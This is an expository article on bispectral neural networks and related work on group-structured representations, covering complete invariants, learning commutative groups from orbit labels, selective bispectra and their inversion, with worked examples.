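# Bispectral Neural Networks and Nina Miolane's Work on Group-Structured Representations

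## The papers, and what a complete invariant is

A program that recognises objects in images should give the same answer wherever an object sits in the frame and whichever way it faces, but different answers for different objects. It is easy to meet only one of these demands. For example, a program that outputs "cup" for every picture gives the same answer when the cup rotates. Comparing raw pixels distinguishes any two different pictures, but it also treats a cup and the same cup tilted by ten degrees as unrelated. It is harder to discard position and orientation while keeping all other information. The bispectrum, a quantity from the statistics of time series, comes close to doing this, and since 2022 a small group of researchers around Sophia Sanborn and Nina Miolane has been building it into neural networks.

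### Who wrote what

*Bispectral Neural Networks* (2022) describes a network that learns from examples which transformations leave an object the same, and represents the object in a way that discards only the transformation. Its authors are Sanborn, Christian Shewmake and Bruno Olshausen, all then at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley, and Christopher Hillar of the company Awecom. They presented it in 2023 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Miolane, who runs a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is not an author, but she is the first of eight people thanked in the paper for suggestions, feedback and proofreading.

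Miolane's own papers use the same mathematics, but in them the network's designer already knows the transformations and builds them in. *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks* (Sanborn and Miolane, 2023) adds a layer to convolutional networks that computes the triple correlation, a close relative of the bispectrum. Sanborn was then a postdoctoral fellow in Miolane's laboratory. That layer required a lot of computation. *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (Mataigne, Mathe and colleagues, including Sanborn, Hillar and Miolane, 2024) reduces the computation with a "selective" bispectrum, a small subset of the coefficients that still determines almost every signal. *Selective Disk Bispectrum* (Lantow and Miolane, 2025) introduces a selective version for flat images under rotation. *bispectrum* (Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues, including Adele Myers Lantow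 and Miolane, 2026) presents a software library that covers seven kinds of transformation and signal.

The stated aim of Miolane's Geometric Intelligence Lab is to use mathematics "to unify the study of intelligence in brains and machines". The lab, Olshausen's group at Berkeley and Stella Yu's group at the University of Michigan together received a $1.2 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to build vision models that discover and exploit the symmetries of the visual world. Shewmake and Sanborn led the lab's part of the project.

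### Groups, orbits and invariants

The transformations in all these papers form a group, which is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo without leaving the set. Rotations of a picture are the standard example. Turning by 30° and then by 40° is the same as turning by 70°, which is again a rotation, and turning back by 70° undoes it. Rotations in the plane are also commutative, meaning that their order does not matter. With mirror flips included, the group is no longer commutative, because flipping a picture left to right and then turning it a quarter-turn clockwise gives a different result from turning it first and then flipping it.

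The orbit of a photograph is the set of images you get by applying every transformation in the group to that photograph. If the group consists of rotations, the orbit contains every rotated version of the photograph.

The output of an equivariant map changes in a corresponding, predictable way when the input changes. Sanborn and Miolane give the example of a network that separates foreground from background. If the image turns by 30°, the outline the network draws should too. An invariant map gives the same output for every member of an orbit. Their example is whether an image contains the colour red, which no rotation can alter. However, the presence of red is nearly useless as a description of an image, since pictures of a fire engine and a tomato both contain it.

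A complete invariant is an invariant map that gives two signals the same output only if they lie in the same orbit. In symbols, φ(x) = φ(y) exactly when y = gx for some g in the group. Such a map loses only the pose, so two photographs of the same cup at different angles get the same description, which no photograph of anything else shares.

Standard practice in neural networks falls well short of this. An ordinary convolutional network slides small filters across an image and records how well each patch matches. A group-equivariant convolutional network (G-CNN) applies each filter in every transformed position of a chosen group. If the group consists of the four quarter-turns, a filter φ that responds to horizontal edges is tried at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and produces one response for each:

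Θ(g) = Σ φ(g⁻¹u) f(u), summed over the pixels u of the image f.

Rotating the image by 90° shifts the four responses cyclically by one place, so the layer is equivariant. To make it invariant, designers usually add max pooling over the group, which keeps only the filter's largest response, max Θ(g). Rotation only reorders the responses, so the largest stays the same.

But every other reordering also leaves the maximum unchanged. Mataigne and colleagues point out that permuting all the pixels of an image can destroy the picture without changing its maximum. Mathe and colleagues raise the same problem with feature maps, the arrays of responses inside a network. Two maps with the same peak have the same maximum even if they differ everywhere else. These examples show that taking a maximum can lose information, but they don't show how much a trained network loses, because a real network has many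 filters and their maxima together preserve more information than a single maximum does.

### Frequencies, and what the power spectrum loses

The bispectrum avoids this by working with frequencies. Consider a signal f with n values arranged in a ring, such as a row of pixels whose right end joins its left, and let the group be the n cyclic shifts. Write w for the complex number e^(−2πi/n), which has length 1 and angle −360°/n. The Fourier transform of the signal is

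F(k) = Σ f(g) w^(kg), summed over g = 0, …, n−1.

Each F(k) is a complex number. Its magnitude measures how much of the k-th wave the signal contains, and its phase (the angle) gives the position of that wave's crests on the ring.

These waves are the irreducible representations, or irreps, of the shift group. A representation assigns a number or matrix to each element of a group, so that composing two transformations corresponds to multiplying their numbers or matrices. Irreps are the basic building blocks of representations. Here the k-th irrep assigns the number w^(kt) to a shift by t places. For a two-dimensional image that shifts both across and down, the irreps look like striped gratings of various widths and slants. The group Fourier transform generalises the sum above to other groups by replacing each wave with an irrep ρ: F(ρ) = Σ ρ(g) f(g). For the image, it gives the amount and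 offset of each grating in the picture.

Shifting the signal by t places multiplies F(k) by w^(kt). The magnitudes stay fixed and the phases rotate, each at its own rate, so the Fourier transform is equivariant. The simplest way to turn it into an invariant is to multiply each coefficient by its complex conjugate, which has the same magnitude and the opposite phase:

P(k) = F(k) conj(F(k)) = |F(k)|².

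The factor w^(kt) from the first term cancels against w^(−kt) from the second, so the product, called the power spectrum, is invariant to shifts. But it loses a lot of information. A shift changes the phases in one coordinated pattern, while the power spectrum discards all phase information.

The power spectrum discards phase, and with it much of what makes a picture recognisable. Sanborn and colleagues show two images with identical power spectra but very different content. A third image shares only its phases with one of them, yet has much the same edges and contours. The problem also arises for solid shapes. Kakarala (2009), in *The bispectrum as a source of phase-sensitive invariants for Fourier descriptors*, gives two that no rotation can align, although their power spectra on the sphere are identical.

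### Three coefficients instead of two

The bispectrum multiplies three Fourier coefficients, with the third frequency fixed as the sum of the first two:

B(j, k) = F(j) F(k) conj(F(j+k)), with j+k taken modulo n.

Shift the signal by t places. The first term gains the factor w^(jt), the second w^(kt), and the third, because of the conjugate, w^(−(j+k)t). Multiplied together these give

w^(jt + kt − (j+k)t) = w^0 = 1,

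so B(j, k) does not change. (The wrap-around modulo n is harmless, since w^n = 1.)

The bispectrum preserves the combination phase(j) + phase(k) − phase(j+k). Shifting the whole signal doesn't change this sum, but shifting one wave relative to the others generally does. The bispectrum therefore keeps the relative phases, which determine how the waves line up to make an edge, and loses only their common displacement. It also contains the power spectrum, since setting k = 0 gives F(0)|F(j)|², as Kakarala notes. It is a complete invariant for signals whose Fourier coefficients are all nonzero.

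One can do the same thing without Fourier transforms at all. The triple correlation multiplies the signal by two shifted copies of itself and adds up the result:

T(a, b) = Σ f(g) f(g+a) f(g+b), summed over g.

Shifting f only reorders the terms of the sum, so T is also invariant. For a general group, f(ga) and f(gb) replace f(g+a) and f(g+b).

The bispectrum is the Fourier transform of the triple correlation. To derive it for a real signal on the ring, we multiply T(a, b) by w^(ja + kb) and sum over a and b. The sum over a turns f(g+a) into w^(−jg) F(j), and the sum over b turns f(g+b) into w^(−kg) F(k). The remaining factor, Σ f(g) w^(−(j+k)g), is conj(F(j+k)). Similarly, the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the ordinary autocorrelation, which uses one shifted copy of the signal instead of two.

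### An example on three points

A ring of three values is enough to show the difference. The signals (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) contain the same numbers, but no shift turns one into the other, because the only other shifts of (0, 1, 2) are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0).

| Signal | Maximum | Power spectrum | F(1) | B(1, 1) | T(0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 2 | (9, 3, 3) | −1.5 + 0.87i | +5.2i | 2 |
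| (2, 0, 1), a shift of the first | 2 | (9, 3, 3) | 1.5 + 0.87i | +5.2i | 2 |
| (0, 2, 1), not a shift of it | 2 | (9, 3, 3) | −1.5 − 0.87i | −5.2i | 4 |

Max pooling and the power spectrum give all three signals the same description. The bispectrum correctly gives the first two the same description and the third a different one.

For a real signal on three points, F(2) is the conjugate of F(1), so B(1, 1) = F(1)² conj(F(2)) is F(1) cubed. For (0, 1, 2), F(1) has magnitude √3 and angle 150°. Its cube has magnitude 3√3, or about 5.2, and angle 450°, which is the same as 90°, so B(1, 1) is about +5.2i. Shifting the signal by one place reduces the angle of F(1) by 120° to 30°, and cubing again gives 90°. For (0, 2, 1), the angle of F(1) is −150°, so its cube is about −5.2i.

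The triple correlation separates the signals with whole numbers. T(0, 1) multiplies the square of each value by its right-hand neighbour and adds up the products. The only nonzero product is 1² × 2 = 2 for the first signal and 2² × 1 = 4 for the third.

Seven of the nine bispectral coefficients are the same for (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1). B(0, 0) is 27 and the other six are 9. The remaining two, B(1, 1) and its conjugate B(2, 2), only change sign between the two signals. This is because (0, 2, 1) is (0, 1, 2) read backwards round the ring, and reversing a real signal replaces every Fourier coefficient, and so every bispectral coefficient, with its conjugate.

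Kakarala reports the same effect in three dimensions, in an experiment comparing a digital model of a human hand with its mirror image. Invariants based on magnitude agreed to machine precision. The bispectral terms that can detect reflection differed by nearly 100% on a normalised scale, but matched after conjugation. Treating a left hand and a right hand as the same object would require including reflections in the group.

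### From time series to general groups and images

The statistician John Tukey introduced the bispectrum in a 1953 paper on the higher moments of time series. According to Brillinger's *John W. Tukey's Work on Time Series and Spectrum Analysis* (2002), the power spectrum suits Gaussian series and linear operations, and Tukey wanted a tool for non-Gaussian series and nonlinear operations. Brillinger says about ten years passed before anyone computed a bispectrum from data.

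The step from shifts to general groups came with Ramakrishna Kakarala's doctoral thesis of 1992, which covered all compact groups, a class that includes every finite group and the rotations in two and three dimensions. According to *The skew spectrum of functions on finite groups and their homogeneous spaces* (2007), Kakarala started from the triple correlation and derived the bispectrum from it. When a group is not commutative, some of its irreps are matrices, and the formula becomes

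B(ρ, σ) = [F(ρ) ⊗ F(σ)] C [⊕ F(τ)†] C†.

The pattern is still two coefficients times the conjugate of a third. The tensor product ⊗ combines the two coefficient matrices into a larger one. The product of two irreps usually splits into several smaller irreps τ, so a block-diagonal matrix of their conjugate-transposed coefficients, ⊕ F(τ)†, replaces the single conjugate. The Clebsch–Gordan matrix C is the change of basis that splits the product.

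The formulas also don't apply directly to photographs, because they assume a signal with one value for each element of the group, as a ring of n points has for n shifts. Rotating a flat image moves each pixel around a circle but never changes its distance from the centre, so the pixels don't match the rotations one to one. Sanborn and Miolane get round this by using a G-CNN, where a filter's responses Θ(g) have one value per group element. They apply the triple correlation to these responses in place of max pooling.

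Lantow and Miolane work directly on the image. Their examples of images with no right way up include cells under a microscope and galaxies seen through a telescope. They expand the image in disk harmonics, patterns that combine a wave of frequency n around the disk with a profile numbered k from centre to rim. Rotating the image by an angle φ multiplies the coefficient a(n, k) by e^(inφ). The product of two coefficients and the conjugate of a third, whose angular frequency is the sum of theirs, is invariant because the phase factors cancel as before.

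All of these constructions require the designer to know the group in advance, either through its irreps or, for the triple correlation, through a table of how each pair of transformations composes. But the triple product has the same form for every commutative group, and only the numbers in the Fourier transform change. Sanborn and colleagues therefore fixed the triple product and had the network learn those numbers.

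## Experiments in which a network learns an unknown group

### One learnable matrix and a fixed product

The Bispectral Neural Network has two layers, and only the first has learned parameters. That layer multiplies the input x, a list of n numbers such as the pixels of an image, by an n×n matrix W of complex numbers. Each row W_i produces one number, W_i x. The rows are random when training starts. If they become the irreps of a group, the numbers W_i x are the Fourier coefficients of x on that group.

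The second layer computes triple products. The difficulty is the third factor. On a ring, the bispectrum combines the coefficients at frequencies j, k and j+k, but in a matrix of learned rows nobody knows which row plays the part of j+k. That depends on the group, which is the thing to be found. Sanborn and colleagues get round this by building the third row out of the other two:

β(i, j) = (W_i x)(W_j x) conj((W_i ⊙ W_j) x),

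where ⊙ multiplies two rows entry by entry. On the ring this clearly works. Entry g of row j is w^(jg) and entry g of row k is w^(kg), so their product is w^((j+k)g), which is entry g of row j+k.

It works for every other finite commutative group too, because the irreps of such a group are single numbers that satisfy ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). Take two irreps ρ and σ and multiply them:

ρ(gh)σ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h)σ(g)σ(h) = [ρ(g)σ(g)] [ρ(h)σ(h)].

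The product obeys the same rule, so it is also an irrep. The second equality swaps ρ(h) with σ(g), which is valid for numbers. But some irreps of a non-commutative group are matrices, which can't generally be swapped, so the network handles only commutative groups.

For a 16×16 image, n is 256 and W has 65,536 complex entries. Swapping i and j doesn't change the result, so the network computes each pair only once, which gives 32,896 outputs. Each output is a cubic function of the input, so doubling all the pixel values multiplies every output by eight. Outputs that range from very large to very small can make training unstable, so Sanborn and colleagues divide the output vector by its length. As a result, a signal and a scaled-up copy of it get the same description.

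### What the training loss rewards

Training needs one kind of label, which is whether two signals belong to the same orbit. The labels don't include the transformation that relates them. For a signal x_a, the loss is

L(x_a) = Σ ‖β̄(x_a) − β̄(x_b)‖² + γ ‖x_a − W†W x_a‖²,

where the sum runs over the signals x_b in the same orbit, β̄ is the normalised output, W† is the conjugate transpose of W, and γ sets the balance between the two terms.

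The first term penalises differences between the outputs for members of the same orbit. On its own, it allows useless solutions, such as a network that gives every input the same output. The second term rules these out by requiring that the input be recoverable from Wx. After every training step, the program also rescales each row of W to length one, which pushes W towards a unitary matrix (one where W†W is the identity).

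The table shows what each term does by comparing three candidates for W on the three-point signal (0, 1, 2) from the previous section and its shift (2, 0, 1).

| Rows of W | First term (squared distance between the two outputs) | Second term (reconstruction error, without γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Each row copies one value of the signal | 1.75 | 0 |
| Three copies of (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 14 |
| The Fourier basis, scaled to length one | 0 | 0 |

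The first candidate keeps all the information but isn't invariant, because its outputs are the cubes of the three values in their original positions. The second is invariant to shifts but also to every other reordering, because it keeps only the sum of the values. Only the Fourier basis satisfies both terms.

Sanborn and colleagues call this the orbit separation loss, although neither term pushes different orbits apart. The separation has to come from the form of the triple product, once W has preserved the information the product needs.

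### Filters learned from image patches

The first experiment tests whether a network can learn the Fourier basis without being given it. Sanborn and colleagues took 100 random 16×16-pixel patches from a database of natural photographs and made two datasets from them. For one, they shifted each patch by all 256 combinations of horizontal and vertical steps, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the opposite edge. For the other, they cropped each patch to a circle, so that the corners wouldn't show the rotation, and rotated it by a random 30% of the 360 whole-degree angles. They trained a separate network on each dataset, in batches containing ten examples from each orbit.

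For shifts, the rows of W became the striped gratings of the Fourier basis, which a mathematician could have written down beforehand.

The rotation result is less predictable. Sanborn and colleagues knew of no published bispectrum for rotations of a flat disk, since the standard theory doesn't cover a group that can't move a pixel from the centre to the rim. But there was a Fourier transform for the disk, whose waves are the disk harmonics. The researchers guessed that the network would learn these, and the trained rows do resemble them. Lantow and Miolane's disk bispectrum came three years after the first version of "Bispectral Neural Networks".

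Both networks also behave correctly on handwritten digits, which neither saw in training. As a digit shifts or turns, the outputs of the first layer rise and fall in smooth waves, while those of the second stay flat. Memorising the 100 training patches and their transformed copies would not explain this. However, the evidence consists only of pictures of filters and plots of outputs, with no measurement of how far the learned rows are from the exact Fourier basis. For rotations, the paper claims only that the rows "resemble" the expected basis.

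### Reading the group off the weights

The second experiment gives a sharper test, because its result is either right or wrong. A finite group has a Cayley table, a multiplication table that lists the result of composing every pair of elements, and this table specifies the group completely. Sanborn and colleagues extract it from the trained weights in three steps:

1. Multiply rows i and j entry by entry.
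2. Find the row W_k that best matches the result, meaning the one whose inner product with it has the largest magnitude.
3. Write k in cell (i, j) of the table.

For the group of three cyclic shifts, w is e^(−2πi/3), so w³ = 1. Leaving out the common scale factor, a perfectly trained network has the rows

W_0 = (1, 1, 1), W_1 = (1, w, w²), W_2 = (1, w², w).

Multiplying W_1 by itself gives (1, w², w⁴), and since w⁴ = w, this is W_2. The inner product of the result with W_2 is 3, while with W_0 and W_1 it is 0. Multiplying W_1 by W_2 gives (1, w³, w³) = (1, 1, 1), which is W_0. Multiplying W_2 by itself gives (1, w⁴, w²) = (1, w, w²), which is W_1. Multiplying by W_0 changes nothing. The finished table is addition modulo 3:

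| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In real training, the rows come out in an arbitrary order, so the table's labels are scrambled. The rows can also carry arbitrary phases. If we multiply all of W_i by a complex number u of length one, the first factor of the triple product gains a u and the conjugated third factor gains a conj(u), which cancel. The loss therefore can't determine u, so the algorithm compares magnitudes, which don't depend on u. Small errors in the weights don't change the result either, as long as the correct row is still the best match.

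Sanborn and colleagues tested all three commutative groups with eight elements. The first is the group of cyclic shifts of eight points, the second combines the shifts of a four-point ring with a two-way switch, and the third consists of three independent two-way switches. For each group, they generated the full orbits of 100 random eight-value signals and trained a network. They then compared the extracted table with the true one under every possible relabelling of the elements and found an exact match for all three groups.

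The diagonal of the table, which shows the result of applying each element twice, is enough to tell these groups apart. All eight elements undo themselves in the group of three switches, four do in the mixed group, and only two do among the cyclic shifts (shifting by zero and shifting by four).

### A non-commutative case, and noise

The procedure above multiplies irreps, so its table describes how irreps combine. For a finite commutative group, this table is the same as the group's own up to relabelling, but for a non-commutative group it isn't. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with Sanborn as last author, uses the columns of W instead. Column g holds the value of every irrep at the element g, as a number or a matrix. Multiplying the columns for g and h component by component gives the column for gh, so the column of W nearest to the result identifies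 the product.

Marchetti and colleagues used this method to recover the multiplication tables of two commutative groups, the six-element cyclic group and the group of three switches, and of one non-commutative group, the six rotations and reflections of a triangle. They also added random noise to the second signal of each training pair and trained 20 networks at each noise level. Most runs still produced the correct table with noise of up to about half the signal's standard deviation, but the success rate dropped sharply beyond a critical level.

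The follow-up network finds the group using a version of the power spectrum, which has two factors where the bispectrum has three. So discovering the group doesn't require the bispectrum. The third factor matters for the original paper's other claim, that the representation keeps everything except the transformation.

The designers set the sizes of the weight matrices to match the irreps of the target group. For the triangle's symmetry group, that means two irreps of size one and one of size two. The only other group with six elements has six irreps of size one, so the sizes alone determine which of the two groups it is. The network still had to find weights that produce a consistent multiplication table, which isn't trivial, but this was not an open-ended search over groups.

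### What the experimenters supplied

The original network had to find the group's irreps, and through them the rule by which the transformations combine. Sanborn and colleagues describe it as learning "purely from the symmetries implicit in data", which is somewhat generous, because they supplied the orbit labels, the assumption that the group is commutative, and the form of the solution, which they fixed in the triple product. In the Cayley experiments, the signals also had exactly one value per group element, so the size of the group was known.

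The orbit labels are probably the hardest requirement to meet outside the laboratory. In these experiments they required no extra work, because the experimenters knew the group, though the network did not, and generated each orbit by applying it. A video of a single turning object could be a natural source of such labels, but the lighting and background would change along with the pose, and the recorded angles might cover only part of the orbit.

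Even so, the result is a good example of interpretability in a fairly strict sense. Researchers usually have to interpret a network's behaviour or look for patterns in its weights, and it's often hard to tell whether their interpretation is correct. Here a short, fixed procedure turns the weights into a table, and researchers can check whether it has an identity element, whether every element has an inverse and whether composition is associative. They can detect a failure without knowing the true group.

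The tested cases are tiny, however. An eight-element group needs a matrix of only 64 weights, and there are only three commutative groups of that size, up to relabelling. The published check tries every relabelling, which takes up to 40,320 attempts for eight elements and would take about 21 trillion for sixteen. Counting how many times each element must be applied to get back to the start would avoid this search, because those counts identify a finite commutative group. The image networks are much larger, but the paper shows their filters and reports no Cayley tables for them. In the abstract of their first version, from September 2022, Sanborn and colleagues wrote that the networks discover "arbitrary commutative group structure" in data. They dropped that phrase from the published abstract, but where they report the Cayley tables, they write that the eight-element results suggest the method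 will work for all finite commutative groups. Three successes on groups this small are modest evidence for that.

### Other ways to learn or build in a group

*Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (Karjol, Shubham and AP, 2026) describes the bispectral network as limited to discrete groups. The network's experiments fit that description, since even the rotations came in one-degree steps. The paper's own method looks for a continuous family of rotations that leaves some function of the data unchanged. Suppose the data rotate in two separate planes, at rates λ₁ and λ₂. The function can contain only waves whose frequencies, m₁ and m₂, satisfy m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ = 0. If the two rates are equal, for example, it can contain only waves that depend on the difference between the two angles. Karjol and colleagues train a network to predict the function while penalising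 waves that violate the condition, and read the rates off the waves that remain. This method needs no orbit labels, but it needs the function's value for each training example.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), with Miolane as last author, trains a network to predict the product of a sequence of group elements. For sequences of two, the training examples are the entries of the Cayley table. The table is therefore in the data and Fourier structure emerges in the weights, whereas *Bispectral Neural Networks* builds in the triple product and recovers the table. Two-layer networks that start from very small weights learn the task one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly each irrep features in the encoding of the elements. Their width must grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Deeper networks avoid this by combining neighbouring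 pairs, then pairs of those results, and so on.

A second approach to structured codes preserves information about the transformation instead of discarding it. *Group Equivariant Sparse Coding* (Shewmake, Miolane and Olshausen, 2023) extends a model of the visual cortex that represents an image as a sum of a few dictionary elements. Here every dictionary element is a transformed copy of one template, so each coefficient represents both a feature and its pose, and moving the image moves the coefficients in a corresponding way. A second layer represents objects as arrangements of these parts. The designer chooses the group in advance, and the demonstration uses synthetic scenes of shifting objects. A companion paper from the same year, *Visual Scene Representation with Hierarchical Equivariant Sparse Coding*, applies the approach to simple scenes in which several objects rotate and shift independently.

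## Theorems on completeness and on why Fourier weights appear

Two theorems help explain these experiments. Kakarala established when the bispectrum preserves everything about a signal except its position in its orbit. Marchetti and colleagues showed why a group-invariant network should have Fourier waves as its weights.

### When the bispectrum determines a signal

Kakarala proved that two signals on a compact group have the same bispectrum exactly when one is a transformed copy of the other, provided all their Fourier coefficients are nonzero. If the group is not commutative, some coefficients are matrices, and these must be invertible. According to *The skew spectrum of functions on finite groups and their homogeneous spaces*, the bispectrum is already complete, so products of more coefficients are unnecessary.

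For shifts of a ring of n points the proof is short, and Marchetti and colleagues give a version that works for every finite commutative group. Suppose two signals with Fourier coefficients F(k) and F′(k) have the same bispectrum, and let r(k) = F(k)/F′(k). Since B(0, 0) = F(0)|F(0)|² determines F(0), r(0) is 1. Since B(0, k) = F(0)|F(k)|² determines the magnitude of F(k), every r(k) has length one. Dividing one signal's B(j, k) by the other's then gives

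r(j) r(k) = r(j+k).

So r(k) = r(1)^k. Frequency n is the same as frequency 0, so r(1)^n = 1, and r(1) must be w^t for some whole number t. Then r(k) = w^(kt), which is the factor that a shift by t places produces.

The ratio r(k) is undefined if F′(k) is zero, and the theorem can then fail. For example, suppose a signal on a ring of eight points is the sum of a constant, a wave of frequency 1 and a wave of frequency 3. A triple product that compared the two waves would need a third wave of even frequency, because the sum of two odd numbers is even, and the signal has no such wave. Shifting only one of the waves therefore changes the signal but not its bispectrum.

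Mataigne and colleagues set such cases aside because they have probability zero and an arbitrarily small change to the signal removes them. For signals of finite extent that don't wrap around, the condition isn't needed. Sanborn and colleagues cite a 1992 theorem by Yellott and Iverson showing that the triple correlation identifies every such signal up to translation.

### Recovering the signal by division

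The bispectrum also contains enough information to rebuild the signal. On a ring, the method recovers one Fourier coefficient after another:

1. B(0, 0) gives F(0), as above.
2. B(0, 1) gives the magnitude of F(1). Its phase is unknown, so set it to zero for now.
3. For k = 1, 2, …, n−2, compute F(k+1) = conj(B(1, k) / (F(1) F(k))).

Setting the phase of F(1) to zero shifts the signal around the ring, possibly by a fraction of a place. To correct this, Mataigne and colleagues shift the result until all its values are real. For a real signal, n positions satisfy this, one for each whole-number shift of the original, and they can't be told apart because the bispectrum is the same for all of them.

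The signal (0, 1, 2) shows this in miniature. Its bispectrum has B(0, 0) = 27, so F(0) = 3, and B(0, 1) = 9, so |F(1)|² = 3. B(1, 1), the cube of F(1), is about 5.2i and has angle 90°. A complex number has three cube roots, 120° apart. Each one gives a signal through f(g) = 1 + (2/√3) cos(θ + 120°g), where θ is the angle of F(1):

| Angle of the cube root | Signal |
|---|---|
| 150° | (0, 1, 2) |
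| 30° | (2, 0, 1) |
| 270° | (1, 2, 0) |

The three cube roots are the three shifts of the signal.

The divisions amplify noise when a coefficient is small. With exact data, a small divisor is harmless because B(1, k) contains the same factor and the two cancel. But Lantow and Miolane point out that noise gives the numerator and the divisor separate errors, which don't cancel. If the divisor is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the numerator becomes an error of 1 in the result. That result is then part of the next divisor, so the error carries into the next step.

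The problem matters when researchers want to recover one image from many noisy copies at unknown angles. They can average the copies' bispectra without aligning the images first, then invert the average. Most of the noise averages out. In a few products a coefficient meets its own conjugate, so its noise is squared and adds a bias, which Lantow and Miolane calculate. For the analogous problem on a ring, Tamir Bendory and colleagues gave up the step-by-step method and fitted all the coefficients together. Lantow and Miolane keep it but replace division by d with multiplication by

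conj(d) / (|d|² + ε²),

which can never exceed 1/(2ε) in size. With ε = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the multiplier is about 1 instead of 100. The price is that poorly measured coefficients come out too small.

### Choosing fewer coefficients

The division method uses only n of the n² bispectral coefficients on a ring, so the rest are redundant for almost every signal. Mathe and colleagues trace this observation to a 1989 paper by Georgios Giannakis. Mataigne and colleagues extend the observation to other groups with their selective bispectrum, which uses a table of the irreps that appear in the product of each pair of irreps.

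The procedure starts a list with the trivial irrep, which assigns 1 to every transformation, and one other irrep. It then looks for two irreps on the list whose product contains a new one, keeps the bispectral coefficient for that pair, and adds the new irrep to the list. It repeats this step until the list stops growing. The division method can use each coefficient kept to recover the new irrep's Fourier coefficients from those already known.

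The octahedral group, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, has five irreps. Numbered 0 to 4, they are matrices of size 1, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Four steps reach them all:

| Coefficient kept | Irreps it recovers | Numbers in the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| B(0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| B(0, 1) | 1 | 9 |
| B(1, 1) | 2 and 3 | 81 |
| B(1, 2) | 4 | 81 |

The selection keeps 4 of the full bispectrum's 25 matrix coefficients, about a sixfold reduction. Because these 4 include some of the largest matrices, the reduction is only a little over threefold, from 576 to 172, when counted in individual numbers, as Mathe and colleagues do. If the group also includes reflections, it has 48 elements and ten irreps, and the procedure keeps 6 of 100 matrix coefficients.

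The choice of the second irrep determines whether the procedure reaches every irrep. If it starts from irrep 3 in the octahedral table, the products contain only irreps 0, 3 and 4, and the procedure stops without reaching the other two.

Mataigne and colleagues prove completeness for all finite commutative groups and for the dihedral groups (the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon). For the two octahedral groups, they only sketch the proof. The procedure runs on any finite group, but they do not prove that its output is always complete. For the dihedral groups, the second step recovers F(1) only up to an unknown rotation or reflection matrix. Kakarala's work guarantees that a valid choice of matrix exists, but the paper gives no easy way to compute it.

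Discarding redundant bispectrum coefficients also makes the nonzero condition more important. On a ring of four points, the selective bispectrum keeps B(0, 0), B(0, 1), B(1, 1) and B(1, 2). The signals (0, 2, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both give 64, 0, 0 and 0, because F(1) is zero for each. The full bispectrum distinguishes them, since B(2, 2) is 64 for the first and 0 for the second. Repeating patterns always have a zero Fourier coefficient, although random signals almost never do.

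### Disks and spheres

In 2014, Zhizhen Zhao and Amit Singer published a bispectrum for rotations of a flat disk in structural biology, as a way to sort electron-microscope images of particles by viewing direction. Lantow and Miolane credit it to them, as do Mathe and colleagues, but Sanborn and colleagues knew of no such bispectrum. Zhao and Singer didn't show how to invert it, so nobody knew whether it was complete.

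Lantow and Miolane supplied the inversion. Their selective version keeps two families of products,

a(0, 1)² conj(a(0, k)) and a(1, 1) a(n, 1) conj(a(n+1, k)),

where a(n, k) is again the disk harmonic coefficient for frequency n and profile k. The first family recovers the part of the image that is the same all the way round. The second recovers frequency 1, then 2, and so on, with one product for each unknown. The phase of a(1, 1) is free, as on the ring, but here every choice is a valid rotation, so no correction is necessary. For a 28×28 image the selection reduces 152,025 coefficients to 97. Its completeness holds up to the chosen level of detail, provided that a(n, 1) is nonzero for every frequency n below the highest.

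Symmetric images break that condition. A centred letter S looks the same after a half-turn, so all its coefficients with odd n vanish, including a(1, 1). Every product in the second family is then zero, and the selective bispectrum describes only the average brightness at each distance from the centre. Lantow and Miolane note that any noise in the image makes the coefficients nonzero. That satisfies the theorem's condition, but a(1, 1) then consists entirely of noise, and the inversion divides by it.

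For signals on a sphere under three-dimensional rotation, completeness is still a conjecture. Kakarala describes the bispectrum as complete for homogeneous spaces, in which the group can move any point to any other, as rotations can on the sphere. But Mathe and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't directly apply to the sphere, because it requires the Fourier coefficients to be invertible matrices. On the sphere, the coefficient at each degree ℓ (the counterpart of a frequency) is a list of 2ℓ+1 numbers. Their construction keeps only part of the bispectrum, so it would need its own proof even if the theorem applied.

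The construction combines selected bispectral coefficients with a few extra invariants, the squared lengths of parts of products of two Fourier coefficients. Once the lower degrees are known, many of the products are linear in the unknown coefficients of the next degree, so a computer can solve for the coefficients one degree at a time. At degree 15, the construction has 380 numbers, compared with 1,124 for the full bispectrum. A signal of this degree has 256 unknowns, three of which only fix its orientation, so a smooth complete invariant needs at least 253 numbers.

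Mathe and colleagues give two kinds of numerical evidence for completeness. First, they checked up to degree 100 that the equations determine each degree locally, meaning that no slightly different solution fits. This check can't exclude a very different solution, such as the signal's mirror image, so they include a coefficient that changes sign under reflection. Second, they tried to rebuild 16 handwritten digits and 16 random signals from the invariants alone. The degree-by-degree solver recovered all 32 up to rotation. Plain gradient descent recovered only 9 of the 16 digits and none of the random signals, but these failures aren't counterexamples because it got stuck before it matched the invariants.

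### Why an invariant network has Fourier weights

Sanborn and colleagues found that their networks learned Fourier waves, and suggested that the bispectrum's uniqueness as a cubic invariant probably guaranteed this result. Marchetti and colleagues' theorem has a different basis and covers products of any number of coefficients, including the power spectrum.

For a commutative group, it makes four assumptions:

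- The network's output is exactly the same for a signal and all its transformed copies.
- Transforming the input has the same effect as applying the reverse transformation to the weights. This is true of any layer that starts by computing Wx from a signal with one value per group element.
- If two sets of weights of the same length compute the same function, each neuron's weights in one set are those in the other times a complex number of length one. Marchetti and colleagues call this property "unitary symmetries".
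- No neuron's weights are all zero.

The conclusion is that each neuron's weights are an irrep of the group, multiplied by a constant.

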